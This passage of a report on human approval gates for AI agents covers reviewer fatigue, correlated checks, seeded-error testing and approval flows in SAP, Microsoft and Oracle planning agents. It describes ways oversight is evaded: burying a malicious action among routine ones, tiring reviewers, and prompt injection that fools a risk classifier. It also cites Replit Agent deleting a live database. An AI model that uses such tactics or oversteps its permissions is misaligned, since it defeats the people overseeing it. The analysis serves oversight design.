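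Tests with known errors avoid most of these problems, because the researchers choose the errors in advance. The radiologists caught 70% of the cancers, the airport screeners caught 79% of the real prohibited items, and six of the ten pilots rejected the computer's bad route. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the radiologists and screeners were there to search and the pilots were there to choose a route, while the testers were trying to finish something else.

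## What the cases predict for approval gates on AI agents

The causes that weakened sign-off on ships, wards and railways should also affect people who approve AI agents' proposals. The table lists six predictions based on these causes. Most can only be tested with seeded errors, because a log of approvals doesn't show what people missed.

| Prediction | Cases behind it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
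| People catch fewer bad proposals at frequent small gates than at rare gates on whole plans, and their detection rate falls faster | Prompts and plans in Claude Code | The same people catch seeded errors equally well at both gates for months |
| People seldom refuse if refusing has become costly by the time they see the proposal | Ever Smart, leave at Hywel Dda | People refuse the same seeded error as often late in a task as early |
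| A second check that uses the first one's data adds little | Annabella, YM Efficiency | The second check catches errors in the shared data as often as other errors |
| People correct software best when they know something it has no record of | Grocery forecasts, car parts | Overrides based on such knowledge are right no more often than others |
| An all-clear from the software makes people miss errors | Annabella's alarm, Pel-Air's scores | People catch as many seeded errors with the all-clear as without it |
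| Judging approvers by speed or punctuality lowers their detection rate | Ward rosters | Teams randomly given a speed target catch as many seeded errors as other teams |

The evidence for the last prediction is the weakest, because nobody measured whether matrons caught fewer errors when hospitals judged them by deadlines.

The prediction about frequent gates has more support. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than permission prompts, although a rejection is not always a caught error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches 20%. When the reviewer judged all 125 actions in the test, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When an automatic check sent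 only 64% of the actions to the reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. These results depend on how fast the reviewer tires, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people.

A gate on a whole plan can fail too. Annabella's chief officer approved one plan per port and still missed the overweight stack. Using fewer gates that each cover more of the work helps only if the error is visible in the plan.

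### Two checks with the same blind spot

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and each of two checks catches 80 of them. If the checks are independent, the second catches 16 of the 20 errors that the first missed, and four pass. But if both checks rely on the same outdated record, there may be ten errors that neither can catch, however careful the checkers are.

| Second check | Missed by the first check | Stopped by the second | Errors that pass |
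|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, independent | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Catches 80%, blind to the same ten | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Catches 50%, independent | 20 | 10 | 10 |

A person who catches half of the errors using separate information is therefore slightly more useful here than one who catches 80% using the same screen.

Many hospitals have long required two nurses to verify a drug before giving it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, note that a documented second check may be independent or "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information influences the second. The record looks the same either way. An earlier review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Few of the studies it covered distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so independent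 checks may work better than the overall result suggests. A person who reads an AI agent's summary of an order before looking at the order itself is also primed.

### Fewer gates

Companies that sell agents increasingly advise against asking people to approve everything. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, warns in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that this leads to rubber-stamping. It suggests letting agents read data freely, having one person approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter rules for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft also argued in a US government consultation that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

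Experiments offer less support. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided on every action. They felt just as much in control but blocked less. They may have blocked less because of the rules rather than the smaller number of prompts, since people whose prompts a model had screened did nearly as well as those who saw them all.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian newborn units, found that units that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. But units with no double check did not clearly differ from those that checked every drug, which is hard to explain if the checks caused the difference. Units that already had many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response, or some units may report more of their errors.

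Someone also has to decide which actions are risky enough to need an approval gate. Turan had a language model judge the 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic role. People might disagree less than the roles did, but a company still has to choose whose judgment to build into the gate.

Standing permissions reduce the number of gates further, but they can be too broad. In July 2025, the coding agent Replit Agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a configuration that let it change live data during development. AWS recommends limiting each standing permission to a specific command or resource and making it revocable. Software also should not readily infer these permissions from past approvals. Salerno and colleagues point out that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

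### Automatic checks before the human one

A program can test every proposal against a fixed limit without fatigue, and in Anthropic's test an automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than people did. The person's remaining role depends on what happens to the proposals the program flags.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposals are bad, and the program flags 18 of them along with 32 good ones. The company can block all 50 flagged proposals and have a person review the other 950, or let the 950 through and have the person review the 50. Assume the person catches 60% of the bad proposals among the 50, where they are common, and 30% among the 950, where they are rare.

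| Who decides | Proposals the person reads | Bad ones among them | Bad ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program blocks flagged proposals, person approves the rest | 950 | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Program passes unflagged proposals, person decides on the flagged ones | 50 | 18 | About 9 |

If the person decides only on flagged proposals, they have far less to read and can approve the 32 good ones among them, but they can also approve bad proposals that the program would have blocked. Blocking all flagged proposals is better if approving a bad proposal does much more harm than delaying a good one. When the program blocks them, a person who reads the other 950 adds almost nothing unless they have information the program lacks.

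AWS advises companies to use fixed rules to decide which actions need approval, not a language model that reads the same material as the agent. Otherwise, a malicious document could cause the model to classify a dangerous action as harmless.

### Earlier gates, and the power to refuse

Reviewing a plan before the agent starts work makes refusal less disruptive, as it did when Yang Ming moved its lashing check ashore. But an early check can't cover facts that are only known later, such as final container weights, and the agent may depart from the plan. The terminal that loaded Annabella replaced a container after the officer had approved the plan, and wards often change approved rosters. An early gate therefore needs a later check that compares the approved plan with what the agent is about to do. A program can do most of that comparison if the plan is specific about quantities, dates and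 suppliers.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. The EU's data protection guidelines require it for a review to count as meaningful, and the crews of Annabella's sister ships showed that officers could get plans changed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the person who oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output. But the person who benefits often knows the work best. A planner who needs the motors is more likely than an auditor to have heard about the supplier's new warehouse.

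Giving reviewers more time may do little by itself, as on the Annabella. What happens when no one answers in time may matter more. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to someone else or blocking the action. Factory software that firms orders automatically lets them go out without an answer. Blocking is safer for a payment, but a hospital can't leave a ward without staff because the matron who approves the roster is away.

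### Reasons for approval

Asking approvers for a reason produces evidence that somebody reviewed the decision, which Uber lacked when it had to defend its dismissals in court. But Amazon asked people to justify overrides, which made refusing more work than accepting. A company that wants more scrutiny should also ask for reasons when people approve.

Written reasons can become a ritual too, as the YM Efficiency's completed checklist showed. A form can also understate how well people catch hazards. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants typically identified or avoided six of eight hazards but completed only one of seven steps in the formal double check.

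It would be better to ask approvers for a fact from outside the software, such as when the supplier last confirmed its delivery time, because they can't copy the answer from the proposal. None of the cases tested this, though, and people would probably start inventing answers if they had to give 400 a day.

### What seeded errors can and cannot prove

Seeding errors measures the detection rate and may also raise it. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of pictures. When the researchers mixed in 50 pictures that all contained the letter and told the students each time whether they had found it, the students missed fewer of the real targets without raising more false alarms.

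The benefit did not extend to errors of a different kind. In another experiment, the students searched for two letters. When all the extra pictures contained the same letter, the students got no better at finding the other. A factory that seeds only wrong quantities may therefore train its planners to look at quantities without finding out whether they notice wrong delivery dates. The realism of the seeded errors also matters, since airport screeners recognize some fake threats as artificial, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*.

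A planner who catches 30 out of 30 seeded errors could still have a true miss rate of almost 10%, by the usual 95% standard. Someone who misses 5% of such errors would get a perfect score about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), and someone who misses 10% would get one about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Showing by the same standard that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

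If the 30 errors were of three kinds, ten of each, the true miss rate for any one kind could be as high as 26%. The overall score may not show differences between kinds of error. In the hospital simulation, 63% of participants noticed an expired drug, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy.

### Where the comparison with ships and rosters fails

AI agents propose actions much faster than shore planners or ward managers do. A ship's officer approves one stowage plan per port, while a developer may answer more than 50 prompts in a session. Attention may therefore fade faster at an AI agent's approval gate than findings from slower gates suggest.

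Agents' actions are also more varied. A stack of containers has a weight limit, but no single limit covers emails, payments and deleted files. A program must first identify the type of action, which is difficult. Yan had a language model read descriptions of the software tools that agents use and sort the tools by their consequences. In a simulation where users had banned one type of action, such as spending money, the resulting filter failed to stop 14% of the tools of that type. The set included many deliberately difficult tools, so the rate for everyday tools may be lower.

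Material requirements planning software proposed orders without arguing for them, but an AI agent can write a fluent explanation for a bad proposal, and an approver may judge the explanation instead of the evidence. The style of the agent's writing may also matter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests monitoring whether an agent's answers become more confident or easier to skim as its user gets tired.

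Outsiders may try to deceive an agent or its approver, a risk that storms do not pose to a ship's officer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind many routine ones. When the system sent 88% of the routine actions to the reviewer, 50 routine actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent only 26%, the attacker needed about 100 routine actions for the attack to work.

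Other differences make the cases look too pessimistic. An agent can redo a rejected plan in minutes without a crane crew waiting, so people should find it easier to refuse. Many agent actions can also be undone, for example by restoring an earlier version of a file, whereas containers can't be restacked in a storm. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should show whether an action can be reversed and require extra confirmation if it can't. People could then review reversible actions afterwards, in batches, and save their attention for orders, payments and emails.

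### What agents in planning software ask people to approve

The makers of business planning software have added agents to the same screens where planners already approve orders. They leave different decisions to people.

SAP's agent for production orders checks whether materials and capacity are available and suggests ways around shortages. When an order meets all the criteria, the planner can approve it and the agent completes the release, according to SAP's *Production Planning and Operations Agent*. SAP's *Joule Agents* (2026) advertises savings of up to 18 minutes a day. Approval can be faster without being careless here, because the agent does the looking up that used to take the time. SAP (2026) says in a compliance brief that its agents work within a company's existing approval workflows and can't exceed the permissions of the user they act for. Existing checks therefore stay in place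 whether they are effective or empty, and the agent may send them more proposals than before.

Microsoft's agent reads suppliers' emails, identifies requested changes to purchase orders and labels each change "Has impact" or "No impact". The purchaser then decides whether to accept the change, according to Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)*. The labels would be a good test of whether people miss errors when software reports no problem. Microsoft says purchasers can identify changes without impact, "apply them right away, and move on", but it also recommends that they review every email and the data the agent extracts from it, and it is hard to do both. Microsoft tested the agent on demonstration data before release, and advises companies to turn on automatic follow-up emails only after reviewing drafts over a long period.

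The impact analysis runs only on emails that the agent classifies as requested changes to an order. If the motor supplier writes, without mentioning an order, that it has moved its warehouse and all deliveries now take three weeks, the agent might file the email under "Other". The purchaser would then see no impact label.

An Oracle inventory planning app makes recommendations that ignore lead times and supply limits at upstream locations, and Oracle's *AI Agentic App* tells users to review them carefully before accepting them. Approvers have a clear job, which is to check the lead times and limits that the software ignores, but they have to remember to do it for every recommendation.

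Oracle says another of its agents, which helps complete work orders, is not available to companies that have enabled electronic signatures for approving completion.

### Applying the predictions to one gate

Oracle's Planning Order Release Assistant moves the human decision from individual orders to a set of rules. According to Oracle's *AI Agent*, a planner uploads a document with thresholds, selects orders and presses "Submit". For example, a rule may hold back any order whose supply will reach a customer's order more than seven days late. If an order passes, the agent marks it for release; it leaves the others for the planner. If nobody has uploaded a document, the agent uses default thresholds. Oracle later raised the agent's limit from 200 orders at a time to 4,000.

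Suppose the garden pump factory submits 4,000 orders, of which 80 are bad. Forty cause delays that the software can calculate, and the other 40 are based on wrong records, such as the motor supplier's old two-week delivery time. The agent holds back 400 orders, including the 40 with calculated delays, and marks the other 3,600 for release.

At a minute per order, the planner needs less than seven hours to review the 400 orders on the shorter list, compared with 67 hours for all 4,000. One in ten of the 400 is bad, so the planner has a reason to pay attention. Refusing an order is also easy, because the orders have not reached a supplier. If the planner used to release everything in bulk, the agent is a clear improvement.

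Planner review doesn't catch the 40 orders based on wrong records. With a two-week delivery time on file, the motors appear to arrive on time, so their order passes every threshold without a warning. The planner may know about the warehouse but never sees the motor order. Even a planner who judges all 400 held orders perfectly stops only half of the bad orders. Oracle has since added a screen that shows which threshold held an order back. This helps planners understand the 400 orders they review, but it doesn't show them the errors among the other 3,600.

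The thresholds should have their own check, since typing 70 days instead of 7 would affect every order. Oracle lists the privilege a user needs to upload the document but describes no second approval of its contents. If managers judge planners by the share of orders that go out automatically, planners can improve their figures by loosening the thresholds.

This analysis would be wrong if the orders marked for release contained almost no bad ones. The factory could find out by calling the suppliers of a random sample of orders, but 30 calls would have only about a 28% chance of reaching even one of the 40 bad orders, and a 95% chance would take about 270 calls. An easier check is to have a program compare each recorded delivery time with the supplier's last few actual deliveries. That uses different data from the agent's rules, and it would flag the motors after the first late box.
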